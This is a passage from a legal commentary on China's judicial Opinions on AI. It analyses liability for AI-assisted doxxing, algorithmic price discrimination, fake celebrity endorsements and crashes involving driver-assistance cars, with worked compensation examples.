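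The company that runs the agent might also be liable, but Article 5 does not cover this. The reviewer could send a notice under Article 7 if the agent keeps producing her address. She could also argue that the company was a handler of her information, which would trigger the presumption of fault. The company would answer that its customer decided what to look for and why. Courts will have to decide which argument to accept, and this matters because the attacker is often anonymous or unable to pay.

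### Filming and eavesdropping with AI

Article 5 also covers people who use AI to film, spy on or listen to someone in a private space or during a private activity, whatever their motive. A landlord who hides an AI camera in a tenant's bedroom infringes her privacy even if he only wanted to detect fires. The exceptions are when a statute allows the recording or the person has expressly agreed, so a notice in the hallway would not be enough.

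A case from Longnan, in Jiangxi province, shows what this kind of surveillance involved before AI. According to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *涉网络“开盒”、“饭圈”乱象等，最高检发布案例* (2026), a man sold "marriage investigations" through short-video platforms, and his helpers fixed GPS trackers to cars, followed people and secretly photographed them. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in August 2024 for blackmail and infringing personal information. Software that recognises a face across many cameras could now do much of the helpers' work. Article 5 refers to private spaces and activities, which would surely include a visit to a fertility clinic but do not clearly include a person's movements through public streets.

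### The doxxing cases that reach the courts

Chinese courts have punished doxxing severely, but the best-known recent case involved stolen data and no reported use of AI. In Chengdu, six people targeted online gamers who disagreed with them. China National Radio's *非法窃取个人信息10亿余条 “开盒”者数罪并罚被严惩* (2026) reports that the group broke into a provincial government platform and took more than 16 million items of personal information, including identity card and phone numbers. They also stole more than a billion items of account data from other websites. They harassed 47 people, five of them minors, and five victims sought medical treatment for depression. Legal Daily describes floods of text messages, abusive calls from strangers and unordered parcels.

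In December 2025 the trial court sentenced the six to prison terms ranging from nine months to four years and five months, and the Chengdu Intermediate People's Court rejected their appeal in April 2026. Some had committed more than one crime, such as infringing personal information and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public-order offence that here covered the harassment.

Much of the trade in personal information works similarly. Yicai found sellers on the messaging app Telegram offering more than 50 kinds of data, including marriage records, border crossings and food-delivery addresses. In November 2025 a court in Jinhua, in Zhejiang province, sentenced 11 people who had resold such records from overseas databases, in deals worth about 1.98 million yuan (roughly $280,000).

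Article 5's doxxing provision was written for a different method, in which AI analyses information that is already public. An attacker can easily combine the two by buying a stolen address and using AI to match it to a pseudonymous account. Using some stolen material should not exempt him from Article 5, and the victim could in any case rely on Article 1033 of the Civil Code. But she may depend heavily on the police, as the criminal cases show. In Chengdu, police seized the group's computers and phones, and prosecutors traced where the data had come from. A victim who sues on her own may not know whom to name as the defendant.

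## Algorithmic pricing and fake celebrity endorsements

Businesses also use personal information to decide what to charge. In one form of this, which Chinese shoppers call "killing the regulars with big data" (大数据杀熟), a platform uses what it knows about loyal customers to charge them more than newcomers. The Opinions' provision on consumers addresses this practice and also covers sellers who use AI to make a celebrity appear to recommend their goods.

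### How two customers see different prices

A travel app records which hotels a customer has booked, how late she usually books and how often she has looked at a page. An algorithm can use these records to estimate the most she would pay. The app can then charge her more without changing the listed price, for instance by sending a coupon only to another customer who seems about to leave. Guangming Daily's *以法治划定算法应用边界 以伦理确立算法向善坐标* (2026) points out that such profiling makes price differences harder to see. Unlike shoppers reading the same price tag in a store, each app customer sees only her own screen.

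In Legal Daily's *黄金会员比普通会员贵211元 APP订酒店遭遇大数据杀熟* (2024), a reporter used two accounts to look up the same type of room at a resort hotel in Sanya for the same time. The gold member's account showed 2,910 yuan a night and the ordinary member's showed 2,699 yuan, with no coupons on either. Customer service said the platform gives newly registered users a discount, but the bill showed only a total, so neither customer could have known about the discount.

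The newspaper also cites a survey by Beijing's consumer association. About 61% of respondents said the practice mainly took the form of different discounts for different users, 46% mentioned prices that rise after repeated viewing, and 37% mentioned different prices at the same moment. These are suspicions, and some have innocent explanations. 新民夜上海 (2024), a Shanghai leisure supplement, explains that a booking site may get rooms in one hotel from several agents at different prices and display the cheapest first. When those rooms sell out, the price jumps, even for a customer who left the page only minutes earlier.

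### What a customer has to show

Under the Opinions, a business is liable if it uses an algorithm to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms for the same goods or services, and this infringes someone's rights and causes damage.

A hotel room with breakfast and free cancellation is a different service from a room without them. It is less clear whether the same room sold by two agents counts as the same service, because the guest gets the same stay but the agents may have paid different prices for it.

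The provision applies only when an algorithm is involved, so it does not cover a shopkeeper who quotes a higher price to a well-dressed tourist. This requirement is easy to meet when a platform's software sets prices or hands out coupons. If a hotel sets its own price, the platform can argue that it only displayed that price, though its algorithm may still have decided which of several offers each customer saw first.

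Most disputes will probably be about whether a difference was unreasonable. Cover News's *依法规制大数据杀熟等行为 保护消费者权益* (2026) lists the factors. The judge considers whether the difference substantially restricts or harms the consumer's rights to know, to choose and to trade fairly, and whether the business set terms for an individual based on that person's preferences, browsing history, and willingness or ability to pay. The judge then considers good faith and business ethics, which leaves wide discretion.

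Damage will usually be the extra money paid. The gold member would have lost 211 yuan a night by booking, but nothing if they had noticed the difference and not booked.

The law already forbade most of this. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and prohibits unreasonable differences in price or other terms. The Consumer Rights Protection Law gives consumers the rights to know, to choose and to trade fairly. Its implementing regulations, in force since July 2024, prohibit businesses from setting different prices for the same goods or services under the same conditions without the consumer's knowledge.

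These texts differ on whether telling customers is enough. A platform that openly charged regular customers 5% more would comply with that rule in the 2024 regulations, because its customers would know. Article 24 has no such exception, and a judge applying the Opinions would still consider whether the platform had based the price on what it knew about each person. Few platforms would announce such a policy. They are more likely to write in the user agreement that prices may vary, and it is unclear whether a customer who never read the agreement "knows" about the difference. A judge should be sceptical, since customers can't learn from a general warning that they are paying more.

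If the platform based the price on personal information, the customer can rely on the presumption of fault in the Personal Information Protection Law, but she still has to prove that she paid more because of her profile.

### The Ctrip case in Shaoxing

The best-known Chinese lawsuit about "killing the regulars" did not establish that an algorithm had overcharged anyone for being loyal. In July 2020, a customer surnamed Hu paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room through the travel platform Ctrip. Ctrip promised discounts to customers in Hu's high membership tier, but Hu learned at check-out that the hotel's own price was 1,377.63 yuan.

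Hu sued and won in a lower court in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province, in July 2021. The Shaoxing Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision the following January, according to Caixin's *Trip.com Loses Lawsuit Over Undisclosed Third-Party Bookings* (2022). The fraud was Ctrip's failure to tell Hu that a third-party agent was selling the room. The court also criticised the company for allowing price gouging on the platform. Ctrip's parent company had to refund the 1,511.37 yuan gap between the two prices and pay three times that amount in punitive damages, for a total of 6,045.48 yuan.

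Hu's evidence compared Ctrip's price with the hotel's, so it could show that the room was badly overpriced but not that another Ctrip customer would have paid less. A new customer might also have seen 2,889 yuan. Hu would face the same problem under the Opinions' pricing rule. The fraud claim would also still be worth more, because the pricing rule provides only for ordinary compensation.

### Discounts, loyalty tiers and demand

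A hotel that raises its price for everybody before a public holiday is responding to demand. A guest who books a week later than a friend pays more because conditions have changed, and the hotel would have charged any other late customer the same. A published loyalty scheme treats people differently, but by rules anyone can read. A discount for customers who spend 10,000 yuan a year, for example, does not depend on a guess about how much one person can be made to pay.

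New-customer discounts are usually defensible too. The State Council's anti-monopoly committee issued competition guidelines for platforms in 2021, which accept offers to new users for a reasonable period as a legitimate reason for different treatment. Under the guidelines, differences in purchase history, preferences and habits do not put customers in different conditions, so a platform cannot use them to justify charging regular customers more. The guidelines concern companies that dominate a market, but a judge could sensibly apply the same reasoning to other companies.

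The Sanya hotel price is harder to classify. A new-customer discount could explain it only if the ordinary member's account was new. Even then, the platform hid the discount inside the total. If the bill had listed "211 yuan off your first booking", the gold member might still have resented the policy but would have had little basis for calling it secret.

A price can also depend on both demand and personal data. For example, a taxi app might raise all fares by 20% in heavy rain and add another 10% for passengers whose travel history shows they never cancel. The 20% increase reflects demand, while the extra 10% is based on each passenger's willingness to pay and looks unreasonable.

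### Proving what other people paid

To prove a price difference, a customer needs to know what someone else would have paid for the same thing at the same time. She can ask a friend to open the page on another phone and record both screens, including the time, the room and the cancellation terms. The reporter in Sanya did roughly this and still could not tell whether the price difference came from a promotion or from profiling.

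The answer could be in the platform's records, which might show the coupons each account received and the customer categories that triggered them. If the customer asks for a copy of her personal information, the copy might include a label such as "not price-sensitive". The Personal Information Protection Law also entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them, but the price of one hotel night probably doesn't qualify.

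In copyright cases, the Opinions make developers produce evidence about their models because outsiders cannot obtain it, as Li Jian explained in Liu Yan's report. The same reasoning applies to pricing software, but accounts of the consumer provision mention no equivalent duty. A customer therefore has to rely on the general rules on evidence that a company withholds.

Once a consumer has produced her two recordings, the outcome will depend largely on who has to explain the difference. Xinhua says businesses are liable for offering different terms "without reasonable justification", which suggests that the business must justify them. The Chinese wording refers only to "unreasonable" differences and does not assign the burden of proof. Judges should ask the platform to explain, because Article 24 already requires it to keep its pricing transparent, only the platform knows why two accounts received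 different prices, and it can easily produce the terms of a genuine promotion.

### When a fake celebrity amounts to fraud

The Opinions tell courts to support a buyer's claim for punitive damages if a fake celebrity endorsement amounts to fraud. For example, someone might pay 300 yuan for a face cream after watching a video in which a famous actor recommends it, when the seller made the video with AI and the actor has never heard of the cream. The actor can sue over the cloned face and voice, but that suit would not compensate the buyer.

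Under the Supreme People's Court's interpretation of the Civil Code, a person commits fraud by deliberately giving false information, or deliberately concealing something they have a duty to disclose, so that someone else acts on a mistaken belief. The seller knew the endorsement was false, but fraud also requires that the teacher believed it and bought the cream because of it. If her messages show that she bought it for her niece as a joke about the obviously fake actor, she was not deceived.

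A case in People's Court Daily's *司法“亮剑”，守护统一大市场公平与活力* (2026) suggests that the seller could not defend the fake endorsement by showing that the cream works. A media company took a video of a performer surnamed Huang selling a face mask, changed the soundtrack so that Huang appeared to recommend another brand, and linked the video to that product. The court held that false publicity under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law includes lies about who is promoting a product as well as lies about its quality. This was a competition case, so the court did not decide what buyers could claim. But the deception was the same, because someone who buys a mask on Huang's apparent recommendation has been misled even if the mask is good.

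Blaming the teacher for failing to spot the fake would probably not help the seller. Zhou Jiahai said at the September press conference, "We cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception." A small "AI-generated" label would not necessarily protect the seller either, because viewers could take it to mean that the actor had approved a digital double, as celebrities sometimes do.

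Fraud is harder to prove against a shop that did not make the video. The seller of parenting books was liable to the education expert for failing to check an influencer's advertisement, but fraud requires intent. A buyer might still cancel the purchase, because the Civil Code allows this when a third party committed the fraud and the seller knew or should have known. She would then get a refund but no punitive damages. If the shop kept running the advertisement after complaints, a judge could infer that it knew.

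False claims about a car's driver-assistance features can raise similar consumer claims, though usually without a celebrity.

### How to count punitive damages

Under Article 55 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law, a business that commits fraud owes the consumer additional compensation of three times the price of the goods or services, with a minimum of 500 yuan. The teacher paid 300 yuan for the cream, so her punitive damages are 900 yuan. She can also return the cream for a refund, which brings the total to 1,200 yuan.

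| Price paid | Three times the price | Punitive damages | Total with refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yuan | 300 yuan | 500 yuan | 600 yuan |
| 300 yuan | 900 yuan | 900 yuan | 1,200 yuan |
| 2,000 yuan | 6,000 yuan | 6,000 yuan | 8,000 yuan |

The minimum matters only for purchases below about 167 yuan, which include many cheap goods people buy from short videos. If the product is food that fails safety standards, the buyer may have a better claim under the Food Safety Law, which provides for damages of ten times the price, with a minimum of 1,000 yuan.

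The calculation is less obvious when the fraud concerns the price. Three times the full price of Hu's room would have been 8,667 yuan, but the award corresponds to three times the overcharge, or 4,534.11 yuan. The smaller figure is understandable because Hu did get a usable room, although Article 55 refers to the price of the service, not the overcharge. If the gold member in Sanya could prove fraud at all, her award for one night would be 633 yuan based on the overcharge or 8,730 yuan based on the full price.

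### Whether small claims can change a large business

A lawsuit over 300 yuan is cheap to file, since Chinese courts charge 50 yuan for a property claim of up to 10,000 yuan. The time and effort are a greater burden, and the seller may have closed its shop by the time the actor exposes the video. Under the Consumer Rights Protection Law, the teacher can claim compensation from the platform if the platform cannot give her the seller's real name, address and contact details. Otherwise, she has to claim it from the seller.

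If the seller sold 10,000 jars, it took in 3 million yuan. Each successful lawsuit costs it 1,200 yuan, so a quarter of the buyers would have to sue and win before it lost all that revenue. If one in a hundred did, it would pay 120,000 yuan, or 4% of its revenue. Punitive damages make a lawsuit worthwhile for a determined buyer, but they will rarely deter a seller that expects most customers not to sue.

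The incentive is much weaker for algorithmic pricing. Suppose a platform overcharges a million regular customers by 20 yuan each. Without proof of fraud, each can recover only 20 yuan, so the platform would just return its gain even if every customer sued and won. With proof of fraud, the 500-yuan minimum would bring the platform's cost to 520 yuan per successful claim, and successful claims by fewer than 4% of customers would wipe out its 20 million yuan gain. The pricing rule's effect may therefore depend on whether judges treat a hidden personalized price as fraud, as the Shaoxing judges treated a hidden seller.

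Regulators can inspect pricing records without waiting for a customer to complain about 20 yuan. Wu Shan's *广东：“大数据杀熟”可处违法所得10倍罚款* (2026) describes a Guangdong regulation, in force since 1 October 2026, that forbids online sellers from secretly setting personal prices for the same goods under the same conditions. The market regulator can confiscate the unlawful gain and fine the seller one to ten times that amount, so the platform in the example could owe between 20 million and 200 million yuan on top of the gain. If there was no gain, the fine can reach 500,000 yuan, and in serious cases the business can lose its licence. These penalties are a deterrent if inspectors use them, but the fines do not go to the customers.

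Competition law is another way to address algorithmic price discrimination. Fu Lin's *人工智能时代平台算法滥用行为及其反垄断规制* (2025) treats the practice as an abuse by platforms and calls for algorithm reviews and stronger antitrust supervision. But the ban on discriminatory treatment in China's Anti-Monopoly Law applies only to companies that dominate a market, so it would not cover a medium-sized travel app that overcharged its regular customers.

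Public-interest suits could make unfair algorithmic pricing easier to prove. Under Article 70 of the Personal Information Protection Law, prosecutors and certain consumer organisations can sue a company whose unlawful processing of personal information infringes many people's rights. The Consumer Rights Protection Law also lets national and provincial consumer associations sue on behalf of consumers in general. A prosecutor or a large association can afford to hire an expert to examine pricing software, which no consumer would do for a 20-yuan claim.

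A consumer public-interest suit usually seeks an order to stop the practice and does not automatically compensate each customer. However, under a 2016 judicial interpretation on such suits, consumers harmed by the same conduct do not have to prove the facts again in their own lawsuits unless the company produces enough evidence to overturn them. If a consumer association proved that an app had raised prices for its regular customers, a customer would mainly have to show that she was one of them and how much extra she had paid. Customers' complaints could also help regulators and prosecutors decide which platforms to examine.

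## Crashes involving self-driving and driver-assistance cars

In September 2025, a drunk man surnamed Wang slept in the passenger seat of a car while its driver-assistance system kept it moving. He was using an illegal accessory (智驾神器, "smart-driving wonder gadget") that evades the system's checks on the driver. The car travelled on public roads for 20 minutes. A court convicted Wang of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and 15 days in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan (roughly $560), according to Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026).

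In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published the judgment as a guiding case. Courts are supposed to follow guiding cases when they decide similar ones, so guiding cases carry more weight than typical cases. Under this ruling, a person who switches on driver assistance is still the driver and has to keep the car safe, even after leaving the driver's seat, as Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) points out. The Opinions add that people who use such accessories and cause a crash can face prosecution.

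Drunk driving is a crime in China even if nobody gets hurt, so the judges did not have to decide who pays for an injury. If the car had hit a cyclist, she would have needed to know whether she could claim compensation from Wang, the carmaker, or both.

### Assistance and automation

Engineers grade driving systems by level. A level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but a person must watch the road constantly. A level 3 system drives under set conditions, and a person must take over when the system signals. A level 4 system needs no human driver within its operating area.

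Chinese law classes systems up to level 2 as driver assistance and systems from level 3 up as automated driving. A mandatory national standard issued in June 2026 defines combined driver assistance as a system that helps with steering and speed while the driver constantly observes the traffic and controls the car. The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* (2026). Zhang Ning, who runs Pony.ai's robotaxi business, told the newspaper that nobody should use the term "automated driving" for anything below level 3.

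Almost all the cars that ordinary people buy count as driver-assistance cars rather than self-driving ones. An industry study by Zhao Wei, Cui Fucheng and Liu Chuntao (2026) found that level 2 systems were spreading quickly to cheaper cars, while regulators had only approved the first level 3 models for trials. Level 4 robotaxis and delivery vehicles were running regular pilot services. The Opinions' most detailed rule on cars therefore concerns driver assistance.

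### When a car is defective

The Opinions have one provision on AI products and another on vehicles. Sun Haoliang describes AI products as those with a physical form, so a car, unlike the Hangzhou chatbot, clearly counts as one.

The manufacturer of a defective car is liable even if it was not at fault. An injured person, such as a cyclist who never bought the car, can claim from either the manufacturer or the seller. Whichever of them pays can recover the money from the other if the other caused the defect.

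Under the Product Quality Law, a product is defective if it poses an unreasonable danger to people or property, including by failing to meet compulsory safety standards. The Opinions tell judges to consider three more factors when the product uses AI.

One factor is the product's nature and purpose. A parking aid that works at walking pace isn't dangerous if it fails to notice a distant lorry, but a system sold for motorways is.

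Another factor is the system's capacity to learn by itself. If a system changes its behaviour after the sale, a test of the car as it left the factory no longer shows how safe it is. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive also makes continued learning relevant to defects, but *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) finds that the directive addresses it only to a limited extent. The Opinions also leave questions about such learning open. A judge could hold a manufacturer responsible for whatever its system learns, since the manufacturer chose to let it learn, or could make an exception if the owner had taught it something dangerous.

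The last factor is how much control the user has. A driver who is ready to brake can correct some of the system's mistakes, so a manufacturer can argue that an occasional mistake does not make the car unreasonably dangerous. This argument fails for a robotaxi because the passenger cannot correct its mistakes.

Dai and colleagues summarise two cases on automatic emergency braking from the People's Court Case Database. In the first, a customer bought an electric car because of the seller's claims about the braking system, then found that the system had substantial limitations in use. Although the manual described the system as an aid that could not replace the driver, a district court in Huaihua, Hunan province, held that the car was defective because it did not meet a consumer's reasonable expectations of safety.

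In the other case, the braking system could not detect certain targets in some situations. The Taizhou Intermediate People's Court in Jiangsu province found no defect because the manual clearly described this risk to users.

Both manuals contained a warning, so a warning alone did not decide either case. The Taizhou manual described the specific weakness, which a driver could take into account. The Huaihua manual had only a general disclaimer, and the advertising had promised more. This distinction is sensible in a dispute between a buyer and a company, but it works less well for a cyclist, who has never read the manual. If a system often fails to detect cyclists, a judge should be slow to accept that a warning deep in the manual made it reasonably safe.

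### Who answers after a crash

The ordinary rules on traffic accidents and defective products apply to smart cars until a statute provides otherwise, according to the drafters' commentary, which Yicai quotes. The Opinions do not create a separate liability system for these cars. Under the approach in the commentary, the judge first divides responsibility among the parties to the accident, such as the car's side and a cyclist. The judge then decides who on the car's side ultimately bears that side's share, which may be the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash.

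The rule on defects also predates the Opinions. The Supreme People's Court's 2012 interpretation on traffic-accident compensation requires courts to uphold a claim against the manufacturer or seller when a vehicle's defect causes a crash. A judge can therefore base the judgment on that interpretation and cite the Opinions only to confirm that the rule covers smart cars.

If a person was using driver assistance and the system worked properly, the driver's side pays for the damage. Suppose a man looks at his phone while his car follows the lane, and the car gives several warnings and then drifts into a parked van. He was supposed to be watching the road, so he can't make the manufacturer pay just because the system was on.

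If the car has a defect and the driver did nothing wrong, the manufacturer or seller should ultimately bear the loss. But the driver's side may have to pay first, because Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law makes it liable to a pedestrian or cyclist who was not at fault, even if the driver was not at fault either.

If the system was driving, the same traffic and product rules apply, but it is harder to decide whose conduct to judge under them. In a robotaxi crash, the injured person would normally claim against the company operating the car, which could then claim against the manufacturer if there was a defect. A crash involving a privately owned level 3 car is more difficult because the owner may have been reading, as the system allowed, and then been slow to take over when alerted.

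Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, thinks the drafters left automated driving out of the rule on combined fault because there is no longer a driver. He adds that people in the car could still have some responsibility for supervising it, and that China has too few automated cars on the road for the court to have learned much from cases. His point about the missing driver fits a robotaxi better than a level 3 car, which still has someone who must be ready to drive. But the omission may not matter much, because the Civil Code's rule on combined causes applies to any two wrongdoers, and a judge could use it in a level 3 case without relying on the Opinions.

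On 25 August 2026, the Standing Committee of China's legislature first considered a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on automated cars. If such a car breaks traffic law while its automated system is active, the manufacturer or importer would face the penalty, National Business Daily reports. Cars with only driver assistance would count as ordinary cars. The rule for manufacturers and importers covers penalties, such as a fine for running a red light, so it would not by itself determine who compensates an injured pedestrian.

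### Dividing a loss of one million yuan

When a defect in the car and the driver's fault both contribute to a crash, the Opinions allow the injured person to claim from the driver and from the manufacturer or seller in the same lawsuit, under "Article 1172 and other provisions" of the Civil Code.

Article 1172 applies when two or more people separately commit wrongs that cause the same harm. Each pays a share that matches their responsibility. If the court can't determine the shares, they pay equally.

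Suppose Ms Chen is cycling at dusk when a car hits her. The driver, Mr Gao, had switched on driver assistance and was writing a message. The car's emergency braking has a defect that makes it miss cyclists in low light. Either an attentive driver or working emergency braking would have stopped the car in time. Ms Chen did nothing wrong, and her loss is one million yuan (roughly $140,000). Without insurance, she would receive the following amounts.

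| Situation | Mr Gao pays | The manufacturer pays | Ms Chen receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court fixes shares of 70% and 30% | 700,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan | 1,000,000 yuan |
| The court can't fix the shares | 500,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan | 1,000,000 yuan |
| Shares of 70% and 30%, but Mr Gao has no money | Nothing | 300,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan |
| Joint liability, and Mr Gao has no money | Nothing | 1,000,000 yuan | 1,000,000 yuan |

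Under Article 1172, Ms Chen bears the risk that Mr Gao can't pay. Joint liability would move that risk to the manufacturer, which would have to pursue Mr Gao for his 700,000 yuan share. The Civil Code imposes joint liability when people act together, or when each person's act would have been enough to cause all the harm. Neither applies here, because the crash wouldn't have happened without both Mr Gao's inattention and the faulty brakes. The same is true of many crashes with driver assistance, since the driver and the system are each supposed to catch the other's mistakes.

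The outcome could be different if the system had accelerated towards Ms Chen just as Mr Gao, who was drunk, pressed the pedal. If either action alone would have caused the whole injury, a judge could impose joint liability under Article 1171. The words "and other provisions" allow for this. Internet Info Agency's English version, *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026), also includes these words, but many news reports mention only Article 1172.

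If the manufacturer goes out of business, as young electric-car companies sometimes do, Ms Chen can claim the 300,000 yuan it owes her from the dealer that sold the car, because the seller of a defective product is also liable to her.

Ms Chen might also be able to claim the full million from Mr Gao. Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law makes the car's side fully liable to a cyclist who was not at fault, and the commentary's two steps suggest that he and the manufacturer divide the liability afterwards. Mr Gao would reply that Article 1172 limits his liability to 70%. The Opinions do not resolve this conflict, perhaps because the drafters were thinking of a victim who sues both. It matters to Ms Chen only if Mr Gao can pay and the manufacturer cannot.

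The Opinions also give no method for arriving at 70% and 30%. A judge will probably consider how long Mr Gao had looked away, what warnings he received, and how often the brakes would have failed in the same conditions. The comparison is awkward because Mr Gao is liable for carelessness, while the manufacturer is liable even without fault. The judge therefore has to compare how much each contributed to the crash as well as how badly anyone behaved. If the evidence is poor, the equal split helps whichever side would otherwise have paid more. Here, that is Mr Gao, who would save 200,000 yuan.

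If Mr Gao had also been injured, he could claim compensation from the manufacturer for his injuries, but a judge would reduce the amount because of his own fault.

### How insurance changes the amounts

Every car in China must have compulsory liability insurance, which pays injured third parties first. The limit set in 2020 is 200,000 yuan for an accident in which the insured car is liable, with most of it reserved for death and disability. Any voluntary liability insurance pays next, and the people responsible pay what remains.

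If Ms Chen's losses reach the compulsory policy's limit, the insurer pays her 200,000 yuan, leaving 800,000 yuan to be divided. With a 70% share, Mr Gao owes 560,000 yuan, and the manufacturer owes the other 240,000 yuan. A voluntary policy with a limit of one million yuan would cover Mr Gao's share, so Ms Chen would be paid in full even if he had no money. If he had neither money nor such a policy, she would receive only 440,000 yuan.

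This calculation deducts the insurance money from the whole loss, which benefits the manufacturer even though Mr Gao paid the premium. Ms Chen could argue that the insurance money should count only towards Mr Gao's share. The manufacturer would then still owe 300,000 yuan, and she would receive 500,000 yuan if Mr Gao could not pay. Article 76 supports deducting it from the whole loss, since it has insurance pay first and divides only the shortfall. But that article was written for accidents between road users and doesn't mention a manufacturer.

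The drafters' commentary gives insurance as one reason for the rule. When the driver has no money and the policy is too small, being able to claim against the manufacturer or seller as well matters a great deal to the victim. But that defendant has to pay only its own share. Joint liability would have done more to ensure that victims were fully compensated, but it would have needed a firmer basis in statute than the Opinions can provide.

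### "Humans and machines share"

Some Chinese commentators call the combined-fault rule "humans and machines share" (人机共担). Shen Weixing uses the phrase for cars with driver assistance in general. Fang Jianzhong describes liability as divided according to the fault of the driver and the product.

The phrase is broader than the text, under which liability is shared only if a defect in the car contributed to the crash. If there was no such defect, a driver who ignored the road pays the full amount, or the insurer does. Fang's version also changes the legal test. A machine can't be at fault, and its manufacturer is liable because the car was defective. If lower courts took his description literally, they might require Ms Chen to prove that the manufacturer was careless, which the Civil Code does not require.

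Sharing liability does not mean splitting it equally. Courts do that only when they can't determine each party's share. The guiding case involving Wang decided who counts as the driver, and the Opinions make clear that a carmaker can still be liable for a defective car. Without that clarification, a carmaker might have argued from Wang's case that the driver is always responsible and the carmaker never is.

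### Software updates and defects nobody could have found

A carmaker can change a car's behaviour years after selling it by sending new software over the internet. The Product Quality Law was written for goods that stay as they were made. It excuses a manufacturer from liability if the manufacturer proves the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation.

Suppose a company sells a car in January, an update in June makes it brake for shadows on the motorway, and a lorry hits it from behind. On a literal reading of the older law, the company can defend itself by saying that the car was sound in January. A court should reject this defence, because the company controlled the update and put the new software into circulation itself. Accounts of the Opinions do not mention a rule on updates, so a lower court would have to reach that result by interpreting the older law. The European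 Directive is clearer because it denies manufacturers this defence when the defect comes from software updates within their control.

The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to send an update. Under Article 1206 of the Civil Code, manufacturers and sellers that discover a defect after the sale must promptly warn customers, recall the product or take other steps, and they are liable for any additional harm if they delay. For a software defect, the quickest remedy may be an update sent to every car overnight. If a company knew in March that its braking system did not respond to cyclists and had a working update in April, it would find it hard to justify not having sent it by the time of Ms Chen's accident in July. If it knowingly left the defect in place and someone died or was seriously injured as a result, Article 1207 also allows punitive damages.

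The *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）* (2023), official guidelines for trials of automated cars on public roads, require manufacturers to have dedicated teams for software updates, data security and functional safety. These duties apply only to companies in the trials, but they would help a claimant show what a responsible manufacturer can do.

Under the Product Quality Law, a manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation could not have revealed the defect. This defence could become important for AI. A driving system may fail in a combination of light, weather and road markings that no test included, and the company will argue that nobody could have predicted the failure.

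The defence should be narrow. It depends on what science could have discovered, so a company can't rely on its own failure to test. If other carmakers already tested their brakes on cyclists at dusk, Ms Chen's manufacturer could have found the problem too. Nor can a company rely only on the fact that nobody can explain why a neural network made a particular mistake, because the company may still have been able to discover how often the network made such mistakes. Even a successful defence would cover only the original design. Once reports of similar crashes came in, Article 1206 would require the company to act.

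### Getting the driving data

Ms Chen can't tell from the roadside whether the system detected her. The manufacturer may have a record of what the sensors detected, when the car warned Mr Gao and which software version it was running.

Under the Opinions, a court can require the manufacturer, seller or operator that controls such data to provide true and complete records of the driving event, as far as the case requires. A company that refuses without good reason risks the same inference as a chatbot provider that withholds its records. Otherwise, the claimant still has to prove the defect. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, had proposed going further by placing more of the burden of proof on the party with more information, National Business Daily reports. He pointed out that good records also protect manufacturers, because the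 records can show that a driver failed to take over or used the system where it was not meant to work.

The records matter most when the system switches itself off just before a crash. A data sheet may show driver assistance as inactive at the moment of impact, though it was steering a second earlier. The newspaper suggests that the Opinions could end this way of shifting blame to the driver. But the Opinions don't specifically mention the practice, so the claimant still needs to find a defect. A manufacturer will answer that the driver of a car with a level 2 system should have been watching all along and did not need a warning. The claimant's best reply is that the system should have recognised the danger earlier, which she can prove only if the record covers more than the last second.

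She should therefore ask for data from well before the crash, and ask soon, because an update could replace the software the car was running that day. Police and experts also need to know what to collect. In September 2025 the China Road Traffic Safety Association published *智能网联汽车道路交通事故调查处理指南*, voluntary guidelines on investigating crashes of internet-connected smart cars.

### Selling assistance as automation

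Some companies have advertised cars that only have driver assistance as self-driving, and others use vaguer terms such as "advanced smart driving" or "almost level 3". CCTV's *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026) explains that such advertising can lead drivers to pay less attention.

The Opinions make manufacturers and sellers liable to consumers for false or misleading claims about a car's level of automation, intelligence, performance or use, if the claims harm the consumers' lawful rights. The buyer doesn't need to have had a crash. For example, if a dealer tells a buyer she can sleep on the motorway, but the car requires her to watch the road, she hasn't received the car the dealer described.

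The buyer's remedy depends on the Civil Code and the Consumer Rights Protection Law. If the dealer's statements amount to fraud, she can claim a refund plus punitive damages of three times the price, a total of 800,000 yuan for a 200,000-yuan car. The dealer would argue that only the 20,000-yuan assistance package was misdescribed, which would reduce the total to 80,000 yuan. The amount may depend on whether she bought the package separately and whether she would have bought the car without it.

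An exaggeration is harder to treat as fraud if the company described the technology accurately in the contract and only its slogan was vague. A buyer could still argue that the slogan misled her, since the Opinions cover misleading claims as well as false ones, but she might get a smaller remedy. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would add a clearer duty for automated cars, requiring manufacturers and importers to state truthfully the conditions in which the system is designed to work and prohibiting them from advertising anything inconsistent with those conditions.

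This rule protects buyers, so Ms Chen can't use it after a crash. But the advertising can still help her prove a defect because, as in Huaihua, it can show what safety people were entitled to expect. It should also affect how the loss is divided under Article 1172. Mr Gao remains at fault for writing a message, but if the manufacturer had told him that the car would look after itself, a judge has good reason to make the manufacturer bear more than 30% of the loss.

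## Copyright: infringing output and the questions left open

*China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) identifies the three most important copyright questions in Chinese lawsuits over generative AI: whether AI output can have copyright, whether training a model on other people's works infringes their rights, and whether AI companies are liable when the output copies someone's work. The Opinions answer only the last. Article 12, the first of the five articles on intellectual property, sets out how judges should divide liability for infringing output and who has to prove what.

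### Why "the AI made it" is no defence

Suppose Ms Qin writes and draws picture books about a fox postman. A stationery shop asks an image app for a fox delivering letters and prints the result on 2,000 greeting cards. The fox looks just like hers. The shop says it only typed a sentence, and the company behind the app says it never chose the picture.

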